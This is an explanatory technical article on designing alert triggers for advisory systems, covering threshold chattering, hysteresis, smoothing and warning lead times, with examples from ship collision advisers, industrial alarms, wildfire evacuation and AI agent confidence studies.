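To see why, we can measure both readings from the mean, in standard deviations. If the first is x, the second is rx + √(1 − r²) y, where y is random and independent of x. The point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two readings fall on opposite sides of the threshold when that direction lies in one of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges cover 2 arccos(r) of the circle's 2π radians.

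With one reading per second, ten minutes gives 600 readings. If r is 0.5, the chance of a crossing is one third, so the signal crosses about 200 times. If r is 0.99, successive readings are almost the same, so the signal crosses only about 27 times.

Thresholds seldom lie exactly at the mean. Stephen Rice, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, worked out in the 1940s how often a smooth Gaussian signal crosses any given level:

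crossings per second = (1/π) × (s′/s) × exp(−d²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation of the signal, s′ is the standard deviation of its rate of change, and d is the distance from the mean to the threshold, in units of s. The last factor is 1 when the threshold is at the mean, 0.61 when it is one standard deviation away and 0.14 when it is two away. The table gives the expected number of crossings in 600 readings. It uses the exact calculation for separate readings, which agrees closely with Rice's formula for the smooth signal and gives slightly fewer crossings for the rough one.

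| Distance from mean to threshold | Rough signal (r = 0.5) | Smooth signal (r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 27 |
| 1 standard deviation | 115 | 16 |
| 2 standard deviations | 22 | 3.6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5 | 0.3 |

If two signals are equally far from their thresholds, the smoother one causes fewer switches, whether it is a confidence score or a measurement of the environment. But a rough signal whose average is three standard deviations from its threshold crosses it far less often than a smooth signal whose average is at its threshold. The designer can't always reduce switching by moving the threshold away from the signal's average, because the consequences of errors and false alarms may determine where the threshold has to be.

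The formulas are a guide rather than a forecast, because they rest on simplified assumptions. Confidence can't be exactly Gaussian, because it lies between 0 and 1. A designer can reduce this problem by converting confidence to log-odds, which have no limits. If the threshold is converted too (0.7 becomes 0.85), confidence still crosses it at the same times. The assumption of a constant mean is more restrictive, because most encounters at sea develop in one direction.

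### Both kinds of signal can be rough

A model's confidence plausibly changes more abruptly than the state of the environment. A ship's position and speed can't jump because it has mass. But when a model is near the boundary between two recommendations, a small change in the input may shift a lot of probability from one to the other. This assumes something about the particular model and sensors that may not hold.

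The ship's adviser reads two environmental signals, the time to the closest approach (TCPA) and the distance between the vessels at that point (DCPA). If both vessels hold their course, TCPA falls by one second every second, so it may flicker around the 15-minute limit briefly before dropping below it. DCPA stays the same throughout the encounter, so if the vessels will pass 1 nautical mile apart, the signal stays at its threshold until they have passed.

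Industrial alarms are stronger evidence that environmental-state triggers chatter. Alarm systems in refineries and chemical plants are advisory systems that mostly read flow, level, pressure and temperature, and chattering is one of their best-known faults. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for these systems, chattering is a problem to find and remove. Engineers often count an alarm as chattering if it sounds three or more times in a minute. The repeated traffic advisories in TCAS II were another example of chattering.

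How much a confidence score fluctuates depends partly on how the developer obtains it. A model that computes its probabilities in one pass gives essentially the same score for the same input, but a score based on agreement between sampled answers varies by chance even when the input stays the same. Suppose a language model would give the same answer 70% of the time in the long run, and the adviser draws ten samples for each reading. The share giving that answer then has a standard deviation of 0.14 from chance alone. It would reach a threshold of 0.7 in only 65% of readings, so the trigger would switch about 270 times in 600 readings of an unchanged scene. Drawing more samples reduces the fluctuation, but halving it takes four times as many.

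### What researchers have measured

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a signal from inside a language model crosses a threshold. The signal, a "fatigue index", is meant to detect when the model's output is deteriorating into repetition. At each token, it combines how much attention the model gives to the prompt, how far the model's internal state has moved from where it started, and whether the entropy of its next-token probabilities is outside a normal range. Marwah and colleagues tested alerts on OPT-2.7B, a small and fairly old model, with outputs of up to 120 tokens.

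The alert switched on or off 19 to 21 times per output with a single threshold, depending on the dataset, and 1.4 to 1.7 times with separate thresholds of 0.50 for switching on and 0.40 for switching off. The alerting scheme also smooths the index over a short window, which may explain part of the reduction. The index averaged about 0.82, well above both thresholds, so the frequent crossings imply large, brief dips.

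Entropy is the part of this index closest to a confidence score, but the researchers counted crossings only for the combined index. They observed that entropy fluctuates with the content of the text while the internal state drifts slowly, so two signals from the same model can differ in smoothness. Neither signal measures the surroundings, so the study doesn't show whether confidence in an answer fluctuates more than an environmental measurement such as a radar range.

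Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied a monitor whose signal is smooth by design. It keeps a running "frustration" score for a coding agent, a system that acts rather than advises. Errors and similar events raise the score, which decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. An alarm is on while the score is at or above 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs, using delays between actions measured on a live agent. In 19 of them, the score crossed the threshold once and stayed above it.

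This steadiness was of little use, because whether the alarm stayed on or off depended mostly on the pace of the work. When actions followed each other within a second, the alarm was on almost constantly after the first crossing. When they were a minute apart, it fired in only one run, and when the gaps were longer, it never fired. A simplified version that Modgil also tested shows why. It adds 0.15 to the score for each error, so five errors in quick succession are enough to reach 0.7. If the errors are 60 seconds apart, the score loses 24% between them and can never exceed 0.62, even if every action fails.

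Modgil's remedy was a trigger that fires only when the score rises past the threshold, and rearms only after the score has fallen below a second, lower threshold. This version fired zero to three times per run in every condition, but its timing did not match the moments when human annotators would have stepped in.

A confidence trigger can be steady but useless. Gemini 1.5 Pro's confidence was 90 for nearly every wrist X-ray, so it would hardly ever cross a threshold of 85. Counting switches is therefore of little use without also counting the cases in which the system should have switched. Neither Marwah and colleagues nor Modgil recorded an answer's confidence and an environmental signal on the same task, so the claim that confidence triggers make a system switch back and forth more than environmental triggers do remains untested. A developer can test it for a particular system by replaying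 recorded encounters and counting how often each signal crosses its threshold.

### Four remedies and the delay each adds

Designers can stop most chattering, but nearly every remedy delays some switches. The table applies four common remedies to an invented case. A vessel will pass at exactly 1 nautical mile, the adviser takes one reading per second for ten minutes, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15 nautical miles.

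| Remedy | Switches in 600 readings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | None |
| Hysteresis: enter alert below 1.0 mile, leave above 1.3 | 26 | None on entering; leaving waits until the distance has grown further |
| Three readings in a row before any switch | 43 | At least 2 seconds in each direction |
| Minimum dwell time of 60 seconds | At most 10 | Up to 60 seconds in each direction |
| Smoothing, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest reading | 86 | About 9 seconds behind a steady change |
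| Smoothing and hysteresis together | 1 | Both of the delays above |

The acceptable delay depends on how much time the decision allows. A nine-second delay hardly matters when a ship has 15 minutes to act, but it would use up about a quarter of the 35 seconds that TCAS II allows for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude.

#### Hysteresis

With hysteresis, a reading has to cross the whole gap between the two thresholds to reverse a switch. In the invented case, that takes an error of two standard deviations, which occurs in about one reading in 44. The adviser spends about 96% of the time in alert mode, which is the safer mode to be in by mistake.

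*Eureka* (2026), a framework for coordinating AI agents in scientific research, uses such a rule to decide whether to keep a specialised agent or return to a generic one, and derives a limit on the number of switches from it. The basic reasoning is short. Suppose the estimate never differs from the true value by more than ε. When the estimate reaches the upper threshold, the true value is at most ε below it. When the estimate reaches the lower threshold, the true value is at most ε above it. Between the two switches the true value must have moved by at least

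gap between thresholds − 2ε

If the gap is wider than 2ε, errors alone can never reverse a switch.

A hysteresis gap that wide can be impractical. With the DCPA error of 0.5 to 0.7 nautical miles that the IMO standard allows, the gap would have to be 1.0 to 1.4 nautical miles, at least as large as the alert limit. This calculation is pessimistic because tracking errors seldom reverse from one second to the next. Smoothing and hysteresis work well together because smoothing reduces the error and so allows a narrower gap. In the invented case, smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.15 to 0.034, which makes a gap of 0.3 almost nine standard deviations wide.

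The position of the gap between the entry and exit thresholds also matters. *Predictive Bayesian Arbitration*, a 2026 paper on moving work from a failing computer cluster to a standby, switches when a predicted probability exceeds a threshold plus a margin, and switches back when it falls below the threshold minus the same margin. This delays entry as well as exit. If the harm from errors and false alarms puts the break-even point for a collision warning at a probability of 1%, a margin of half a percentage point delays the warning until 1.5%. Keeping the entry threshold at 1% and lowering only the exit threshold avoids that delay.

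*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a reliability monitor for AI agents that uses the second arrangement. The monitor combines 20 signals, such as whether processes are running and tool calls succeed, into a score from 0 to 100. It moves from "Safe" to "Watch" when the score falls to 85, and back only when the score recovers to 88. It moves from "Watch" to "Alert" below 70 and back at 73. Below 50, only a person can restore normal operation, so the monitor can't switch back and forth across that threshold on its own. Whether a 3-point gap is enough at the other thresholds depends on how much the score moves between readings.

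#### Several readings in a row

Bailo's "unsure" trigger for *Doom* fires only after confidence has been low for three decisions in a row. Alarm engineers do the same with a delay timer, which holds back an alarm until the reading has been beyond its limit for a set time. They call the gap in a hysteresis rule a deadband. Commonly quoted starting deadbands are 5% of the normal range for flow and level, 2% for pressure and 1% for temperature. The commonly quoted starting delays are 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for level and temperature. Engineers adjust these values to the noise in each signal and the time the operator needs.

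Naseeb Adnan, Iman Izadi and Tongwen Chen published a method in 2011 for calculating how much deadbands and delay timers delay detection. A small delay can prevent most false alarms. Suppose readings are independent and fall beyond the limit 5% of the time in normal conditions and 90% of the time during a fault. If one reading beyond the limit sounds the alarm, there is on average one false alarm every 20 readings, and a fault is detected after 1.1 readings. If the alarm requires three such readings in a row, the averages rise to one false alarm every 8,420 readings, or more than two hours at one reading per second, and 3.7 readings to detect a fault.

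The result depends heavily on the readings being independent. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.99, three in a row carry little more information than one, and the rule adds delay without filtering out much noise. The timer then has to run much longer than the errors persist.

#### Minimum dwell time and cooldown

A minimum dwell time limits how often a system can switch, however noisy the signal. If the minimum is 60 seconds, the system can switch no more than ten times in ten minutes. *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems* (2026) combines a minimum dwell time with separate thresholds for raising and lowering the mode in a three-mode system. The system raises the mode when either of two indicators is high, but lowers it only when both have fallen below their lower thresholds. It cannot change mode in either direction until the minimum time has passed.

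Applying the dwell time to every mode change is dangerous in a safety-critical adviser. If the adviser has just returned to routine mode and a vessel suddenly turns towards the ship, a 60-second dwell time keeps it silent until the time is up. The designer can avoid this by applying the dwell time only to changes that make the mode less urgent, so that the adviser can still switch to a more urgent mode at once. Some alerts will then last longer than necessary.

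*REGAL* (2026), a system for monitoring company software, combines hysteresis with a cooldown, which limits how often it repeats an alert for the same metric at the same severity. A cooldown reduces noise without delaying the first alert. At sea, though, it would have to apply to each vessel separately, because if "vessel inside 1 nautical mile" counted as a single metric, a warning about one vessel could suppress the warning about another.

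#### Smoothing

The usual form of smoothing replaces each reading with a weighted average of the new reading and the previous result:

new value = w × reading + (1 − w) × previous value

With w = 0.1, successive smoothed values have a correlation of 0.9 if the original errors were independent. When the true value is at the limit, this reduces the crossings only from 300 to 86. Smoothing is far more effective when the true value is further from the limit, because it also narrows the spread of the errors. If the vessel were going to pass at 1.15 nautical miles, one standard deviation above the limit, the unsmoothed signal would cross the limit about 160 times in 600 readings. After smoothing, the limit would be more than four standard deviations away, and the adviser would almost never switch by mistake.

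Smoothing makes the score lag a steady change by (1 − w)/w readings, or nine in this case. It can also hide a brief but real event. If a buoy comes into view and causes confidence to drop from 0.9 to 0.3 for two readings, the smoothed score would fall only to about 0.79, and a trigger at 0.7 would not fire.

### Why fast switching can make stable modes unstable

Chattering can make a control system unstable even when each of its modes is stable. Disturbances may die out when the system stays in any one mode but grow when it switches rapidly between two. In 1999, João Hespanha and Stephen Morse published a theorem that gives a safe rate of switching. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual work with no measurements, Goujon (2026) uses this theorem to argue for limits on how often software agents change their behaviour.

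The theorem limits the average rate of switching instead of the time between any two switches. Over any period of length T, it requires that

number of switches ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. Suppose that in every mode the disturbance shrinks at a rate of at least λ, and that a switch can multiply it by at most μ. The system is stable if

τ > ln(μ) / λ

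For example, if every mode halves a disturbance in 10 seconds and a switch can multiply it by 4, two halvings undo the effect of one switch. Any average dwell time above 20 seconds therefore keeps the system stable. A system that switches faster may also be stable.

Hysteresis can provide the dwell time if the signal changes gradually. If the DCPA can change by no more than 0.1 nautical miles per minute, it needs at least three minutes to cross a gap of 0.3 nautical miles between the two switching thresholds. Hysteresis doesn't guarantee this minimum if measurement errors can move the measured value across the gap at once.

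Designers can't get a numerical switching limit for an adviser from the theorem, because it requires every mode to be stable on its own. The routine mode of a collision adviser fails that condition when two ships are on a collision course, since the danger does not fade while the adviser stays silent. The effect of a switch also depends on what the officer does next, and nobody has a reliable equation for that. The concept of an average limit is still useful because it permits an urgent switch soon after the previous one, which a fixed minimum dwell time would forbid.

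### A confidence gate in finance

A designer can also try to prevent needless switches by requiring a minimum confidence before the system leaves a default mode. *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making* (Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) tests this requirement on historical market data. The system chooses which of three goals an investment program should pursue: high returns, low losses, or a balance between return and risk. The program then recommends assets or sets a portfolio. To choose the goal, a small model uses statistics on recent returns to give each goal a probability. Its confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the gap is below a threshold, the system defaults to the goal of low losses.

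The researchers compared five thresholds at 61 points in time, two weeks apart. They scored each choice by whether its result over the next six months came within a small margin of the best of the three.

| Confidence threshold | Share of good choices | Share of decisions sent to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0.519 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.549 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.544 | 56% |
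| 0.4 | 0.516 | 74% |

A moderate gate did better than no gate or a strict one, probably because low-confidence proposals were often worse than the default, so rejecting them helped, while a strict gate also rejected proposals that were better. Always choosing the default would have scored 0.524.

The differences are small. The gain from 0.519 to 0.563 corresponds to fewer than three of the 61 decisions, and the six-month periods overlap so much that they cover only about five separate half-years. The paper reports a confidence interval for the gain over the fixed default (0.012 to 0.071), but not for the differences between thresholds. By the paper's definition, a system that always picked the best goal in hindsight would score 1, but its reported score is 0.615, so the reported figures must measure something slightly different from what the definition describes.

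Sakurai and colleagues report less about chattering than about accuracy. With a confidence threshold of 0.2, their system changed goals at 46% of the steps, compared with 59% for a language model that chose the goal directly. They don't give the figure for their system without the gate, so the gate's effect on switching is unknown. A gate with a single threshold can add switches. If the model proposes high returns every time and its confidence keeps crossing 0.2, the ungated system never changes goal, while the gated one alternates between high returns and low losses. The researchers describe a cap on the number of recent switches that could limit this, but report no results for it.

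### A fee for each switch produces two thresholds

The remedies so far impose hysteresis from outside. A designer can also assign a cost to switching and calculate the best policy, just as the cost rule for deferral weighs errors against interruptions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated project that either a human directs with AI assistance or an AI runs alone. The AI makes mistakes, and each mistake makes further ones more likely for a while. Human checking weakens that effect but costs money. The modeled system acts rather than only advising, so switching changes who does the work.

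In the model, the controller chooses a switching rate ν instead of an exact moment to switch. Let G be the expected gain from being in the other mode. Each switch costs a fee of 0.20, and a high rate has an additional cost of 0.15ν², so the controller maximises

ν(G − 0.20) − 0.15ν²

The best switching rate is (G − 0.20) / 0.30, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4, where G is how much better the other mode is. If G is 0.50, the rate is 1 and the average wait before switching is one time unit, in a project that lasts eight.

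This formula implies separate thresholds for handing over and taking back control, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The human hands over to the AI only if AI control is worth at least 0.20 more than human control, and takes back control only if AI control is worth at least 0.20 less. Between those points, the best switching rate is zero in both modes. The gap is twice the fee, so a designer who can estimate the fee can calculate how much hysteresis to use. The thresholds apply to the difference in expected value between the modes, so turning them into thresholds on confidence or range requires a model of how those signals affect that difference.

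Yan and colleagues also trained a learning program to make these decisions without full knowledge of the model, and varied the fee.

| Fee per switch | Switches, starting with AI control | Switches, starting with human control | Time under human control (AI start / human start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 45% / 58% |
| 0.20 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 46% / 58% |
| 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 43% / 83% |

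The highest switching penalty reduced switching considerably, but the lowest did not increase it. Each penalty had its own separately trained policy, and the error estimates leave out variation between training runs, so the small difference between 0.10 and 0.20 may be due to chance in training.

With the highest fee, the starting mode also had much more influence. Projects that began under human control stayed there for 83% of the time, compared with 43% for those that began under AI control, although the conditions were otherwise the same. Any form of hysteresis has this effect, because inside the gap the current mode depends on the past. The start-up mode of a ship's adviser is therefore a safety decision. If a vessel's DCPA is already between the two thresholds when the officer switches the adviser on, the adviser should start in alert.

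## Does the switch come in time for the decision?

A steady trigger with a well-calibrated signal is useless if it fires after the officer has run out of options. To find the latest time it can fire, a designer adds up how long each stage takes and counts back from the danger.

### Counting back from the closest approach

Suppose the cargo ship needs 4 minutes to turn far enough to pass another vessel safely, so the decision point is 4 minutes before the closest approach. The officer needs 2 minutes to read the recommendation, check it against the radar and decide, and the designer adds 1 minute in reserve. The system therefore needs a lead time of 3 minutes before the decision point, so it must switch to directive mode at least 7 minutes before the closest approach.

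The adviser also needs time to detect the condition. If smoothing and a delay timer hold back the switch by 30 seconds, the designer has to set the threshold at 7.5 minutes.

| Stage | Time it takes | Latest start before the closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the condition | 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Reserve | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| Reading and deciding | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Turning | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

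By this count, the 6-minute limit in the original example is too late. Because of the detection delay, the recommendation would appear 5.5 minutes before the closest approach, and the officer would have 1.5 minutes instead of the 2 needed.

Detection can take far more than 30 seconds. The IMO standard sets the accuracy a radar plot must have after three minutes of steady tracking. If a vessel comes out from behind a headland 9 minutes before closest approach, the adviser won't have a passing distance of that accuracy until 6 minutes before closest approach. It must either switch earlier on a rougher estimate or switch too late.

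A designer can build this budget into a trigger based on TCPA, because TCPA is itself a time. A confidence score doesn't measure how much time is left, so it may fall below 0.7 twelve minutes before the closest approach or only three.

### Trigger lines for wildfires

Researchers have worked out this kind of backward count in detail for wildfire evacuation. Fire commanders in the United States often choose a ridge, river or road as a trigger point and recommend evacuation when the fire crosses it, so the state of the environment triggers the advice. Li (2017) notes that a trigger point should be prominent so that decision makers are more likely to notice the crossing. However, a ridge that is easy to see may be too close to the town.

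The WUIVAC model calculates where the line should be. Larsen, Dennison and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating dynamic wildfire evacuation trigger buffers using the 2003 Cedar Fire*, describe its three steps:

- Divide the map into square cells and estimate how fast fire would spread from each cell in eight directions, given the wind, vegetation, moisture and slope.
- Convert these speeds into travel times between neighbouring cells.
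- Start at the community and work outwards, adding up the shortest travel times until the total equals the time the evacuation needs.

The area inside the resulting line is the trigger buffer. It extends furthest upwind, because a fire coming from that side arrives soonest.

For example, suppose five strips of land lie between a fire and a town, and the fire would need 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes to cross them, starting with the strip nearest the town. The four nearest strips take 140 minutes together, so if the evacuation needs 160 minutes, the trigger line lies 20 minutes of fire travel into the fifth strip. If a stronger wind doubled the fire's speed, the fire would cross all five strips in 100 minutes, and the line would have to lie beyond them.

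Somebody originally had to supply the evacuation time. *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models* (Li, Cova and Dennison, 2019) estimated it by simulating the traffic. This estimate includes the time households need to receive the warning, prepare and drive out. For Julian, California, the estimate was that 95% of the evacuating residents would need 160 minutes to reach safety in one scenario and 292 minutes with twice the travel demand. A ridge that gives enough warning in the first scenario could give more than two hours too little in the second.

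Because departure times and the number of cars vary, Li and colleagues run the simulation many times to estimate the probability that each buffer is large enough. If 80 of 100 runs finish within 150 minutes, the probability for a 150-minute buffer is 80%. The simulation assumes that every household leaves after the warning and takes the shortest route to the nearest exit, so a real evacuation could well take longer.

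Larsen and colleagues compared evacuation buffers of 1, 2 and 3 hours with the course of the Cedar Fire, which reached a neighbourhood on the edge of Poway, California, at around 6 a.m. The neighbourhood had about 160 homes and one road out. The buffers extended up to 126, 280 and 1,410 metres beyond the fire's position at the corresponding hour, so each would have triggered an evacuation earlier than intended.

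The largest of these errors is considerable because the fire advanced only about 1,600 metres in those three hours. The wind forecast is a likely cause. It predicted 45 to 55 km/h for 3 a.m., while the two nearest weather stations, both at least 25 kilometres away, measured 14.5 and 27 km/h. The results for the shorter buffers are weak evidence because the fire's positions at 4 and 5 a.m. came from a second simulation that uses the same equations for fire spread. The researchers had also adjusted the second simulation's wind settings until it matched the fire's mapped position at 6 a.m.

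Larsen and colleagues regard triggering too early as much less serious than triggering too late. If the fire turns away, an early trigger causes an unnecessary evacuation, which is expensive and disruptive. A late trigger can leave people on the road when the fire arrives.

One fire may also require several trigger lines. In *Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance*, Fryer, Dennison and Cova (2013) calculated crews' escape times in scenarios based on California's 2007 Zaca fire. From the far end of one road, a crew needed 12 minutes to reach safety in a fire engine and 86 minutes on foot. On another route, a bulldozer needed up to 173 minutes. Escape time affected the size of the buffers more than any other factor, including wind and fuel moisture. If a commander set the buffer for a fire engine and it broke down, the warning would come 74 minutes too late for the crew to escape on foot.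 A ship's advisory system has the same problem if its designer assumes one turning time for all speeds and loads.

### Confidence in long tasks becomes informative late

A confidence trigger can give a useful early warning only if low confidence early in a task predicts failure at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on language-model agents that search the web and answer questions on their own, so the study concerns systems that act. It used three sets of questions:

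- 200 from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online
- 289 from BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart
- 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert-level knowledge

Five openly available models attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. The models ranged in size from Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters, to Kimi K2.6, with a trillion. At every step, the model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

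At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, so it separated successful attempts from failed ones well. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. Even 90% of the way through, all five were below 0.70. Combining the five signals did not help.

#### Why early confidence says little about the outcome

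The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per attempt. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over the first four searches, while it was combining the clues more usefully. The next step led to the right person. A trigger at 60 would have interrupted the agent just before it succeeded.

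Confidence became more informative after the last change of direction. For one model on BrowseComp, AUROC on medium-difficulty questions rose from 0.54 just before that change to 0.82 five steps later. It also rose on easy and hard questions. A live system can't be set to wait for the last change, because there is no way to tell at the time which change will be the last.

The wording of the confidence question may also matter. In the main experiment, the model rated how likely its next step was to produce useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked one model, in two other wordings, whether its current path would lead to the answer. An early trigger would need an estimate of how likely the agent is to find the answer by any route, and none of the three wordings measured that.

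#### What a late signal can be used for

Early confidence is a poor trigger. Halfway through, 96% of the attempts that later failed were below a threshold of 90, but so were most of the others. Of the attempts below it, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all attempts, so the alarm added almost no information. At the last step, the same threshold flagged 76% of the failures, and 88% of the attempts below it had failed.

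A confidence signal that comes after the agent has finished its work can only help decide whether to accept the answer. Li and colleagues compared two ways of using confidence. In one, the agent stopped and reconsidered whenever its confidence fell below 80 during the task. In the other, the agent finished the task and restarted it if its final confidence was below 90. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

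A ship cannot repeat an approach the way an agent can repeat a web search, so an adviser's final confidence can come too late. Whether it does depends on when the analysis ends. If the adviser starts to work out a manoeuvre 10 minutes before the closest approach and takes 20 seconds, its final confidence is available well before the 7-minute mark. If it keeps revising its analysis as the vessels converge, its confidence may become informative only after the decision point.

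#### Two exceptions

Early confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Halfway through, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The researchers suggest this is because commands change files, which limits what the agent can do next, whereas searches change nothing. Consistent with this, agents changed direction in only half of their attempts. A ship's turn also limits what can follow, so early confidence might be more useful at sea than in web search, but the researchers didn't test that.

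A progress trigger also gave an earlier signal than confidence did. In a small additional experiment, a second model, GLM-5.1, read the record of GLM-4.7's attempts up to a given point and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. The table shows the AUROC of each signal on BrowseComp.

| Share of the attempt completed | Stated confidence | Repeated failed searches |
|---|---|---|
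| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor performed better than the agent's own confidence until the end, when the agent's confidence performed better. An AUROC of 0.68 is still modest, and the experiment covered only one agent and one set of questions.

### An earlier cue is not always better

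A person may also respond to an early warning by putting the problem off. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments on this, which are especially relevant because the system only advised. Students supervised five simulated drones, guiding them to targets and steering them around 18 hazard areas, one of which moved every four seconds. When a drone was heading for a hazard, the hazard flashed blue, and the student decided what to do. Each student completed two 10-minute sessions.

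The researchers compared two triggers for the flashing cue. The critical-event trigger used only the state of the environment and fired as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard. The hybrid trigger combined the time left before the drone reached the hazard with eye-tracking data, and fired only when the student's estimated probability of failing to act was high enough. That estimate was based partly on how long the student took to look at the objects involved and how often the student looked at irrelevant ones.

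The first experiment tested whether the cue's accuracy mattered, using data from 22 students. One group had the hybrid trigger. The other group's cue appeared by the same rule but on a randomly chosen hazard. Drones suffered damage an average of 1.86 times with the accurate cue and 3.95 times with the random one. Students looked at 61% of the accurate cues but only 25% of the random ones. The mix of error types did not differ significantly between the groups.

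The second experiment compared the hybrid trigger with the critical-event trigger, using data from 45 students.

| | Critical-event trigger | Hybrid trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from cue to hazard | 40.9 seconds | 26.8 seconds |
| Average number of times drones were damaged | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Times a student saw the problem but dealt with something else first | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Time from looking at the cue to acting | 7.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

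The earlier cue gave students 14 more seconds, but the difference in damage was not statistically significant. With the earlier cue, a larger share of the errors were delay errors, in which the student saw the problem, turned to something else and didn't return in time. The researchers attribute these to failures of memory and planning. With the later cue, a larger share were noticing errors, in which the student never looked at the problem, although this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

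Average damage was lower with the earlier cue, and 45 students may be too few to detect a real difference, so the results don't show that the later cue was better. The hybrid trigger could also withhold the cue when the student already seemed likely to act, so the two triggers differed in more than timing. The experiment does show that people can use extra warning time for other tasks, so a designer can't assume that they will respond sooner.

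Gartenberg and colleagues suggest giving an early cue so that the operator notices the problem and a later one as a reminder when it becomes urgent. They did not test this combination, but TCAS II works similarly, with a traffic advisory followed by a resolution advisory. On the ship, alert mode at 15 minutes and directive mode at 7 would serve as the two cues. The researchers caution that delay errors may be rarer among trained operators, and that they can occur only when several problems compete for attention. An officer with one vessel on the radar has little reason to put off dealing with it, unlike an officer with six.

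### Forecasting the need for a takeover

A trigger can gain lead time by using a forecast of the state instead of its present value. TCPA and tau are simple forecasts. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes a more general method for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Such a car acts rather than advises, but its request, like a warning, has to leave the driver time to respond. The method forecasts road conditions and the driver's attention, whereas some other designs predict the automation's own failures.

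The car can drive itself only within certain limits, such as a type of road or a minimum visibility. The system repeatedly estimates the probability that conditions will be outside those limits k time steps ahead. It issues a standard warning when the probability passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. At the critical level, it also compares the expected results of automated and manual driving, given how attentive the driver is likely to be. It asks the driver to take over if manual driving looks better, and otherwise stops the car.

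Looking further ahead gives the driver more time but makes the forecast less certain. In the simplest version of the method, the state changes by an independent random amount at each step. If σ is the standard deviation of one step, then after k steps

standard deviation of the forecast = σ√k

Suppose the car needs at least 200 metres of visibility, visibility is now 300 metres, and σ is 20 metres per half-second step. Ignoring sensor error, the forecast for 5 seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 63 metres, so the probability that visibility will be below the limit is 6%. For 20 seconds ahead, the standard deviation is 126 metres and the probability is 21%. A trigger set at 10% would fire on the longer forecast but not on the shorter one. Using the longer forecast would give the driver four times as long to respond, but visibility would still be sufficient at the forecast time in about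 four cases out of five.

Ríos Insua and colleagues state that the forecast should reach at least as far ahead as the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer. Their example of ten half-second steps looks 5 seconds ahead, but that figure only illustrates the method. They tested the method in a simulation without human drivers, so a designer would still have to measure how long drivers, including distracted ones, need to take over.

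The simulation also shows that a takeover request can come too late to help. It divides the road into cells, and the car's sensors detect a rock three cells ahead. At its top automated speed, the car covers those three cells in one time interval. An attentive driver needs one interval to respond and a distracted driver needs three, so a request made when the rock is detected can't help a distracted driver. The car has to brake by itself or, if it predicts that the driver is distracted, drive more slowly before any rock is detected. An advisory system on a ship can't do either, so its designer has to make sure that the sensors detect hazards far enough ahead to allow for the slowest plausible response.

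### How to score timing

Developers often score a trigger by the share of readings at which the system was in the right mode. A trigger that always switches too late can score well on this measure. Suppose each test encounter begins 20 minutes before the closest approach, with one reading per second, and the adviser should be in directive mode for the last 7 minutes. The table compares two triggers.

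| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to directive mode, before the closest approach | 3 minutes 50 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Readings in the right mode | 84% | 75% |
| Lead time before the decision point | −10 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Margin after 2 minutes for reading and deciding | −2 minutes 10 seconds | 6 minutes |

Trigger A is right more often, but its recommendation always appears after the last moment to begin the turn. Trigger B switches earlier than necessary and gives the officer time to decide in every encounter.

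The last row is the most useful measure:

margin = lead time − time needed to read and decide

Fryer and colleagues use a similar measure for firefighters. Their safety margin is the time the fire takes to reach the safety zone minus the time the firefighter takes to get there. A negative value means the fire traps the firefighter.

A developer should report the share of decision points with a margin of at least zero, or at least the chosen reserve, because an average can hide failures. Margins of 6, 5, 5, 4 and −1 minutes average 3.8 minutes, even though one of the five recommendations came too late. An encounter in which the trigger never fired has no margin, but the developer should count it as a failure rather than exclude it. Li and colleagues use this kind of measure when they attach a probability to each wildfire buffer, which is the share of simulated evacuations that finish in time.

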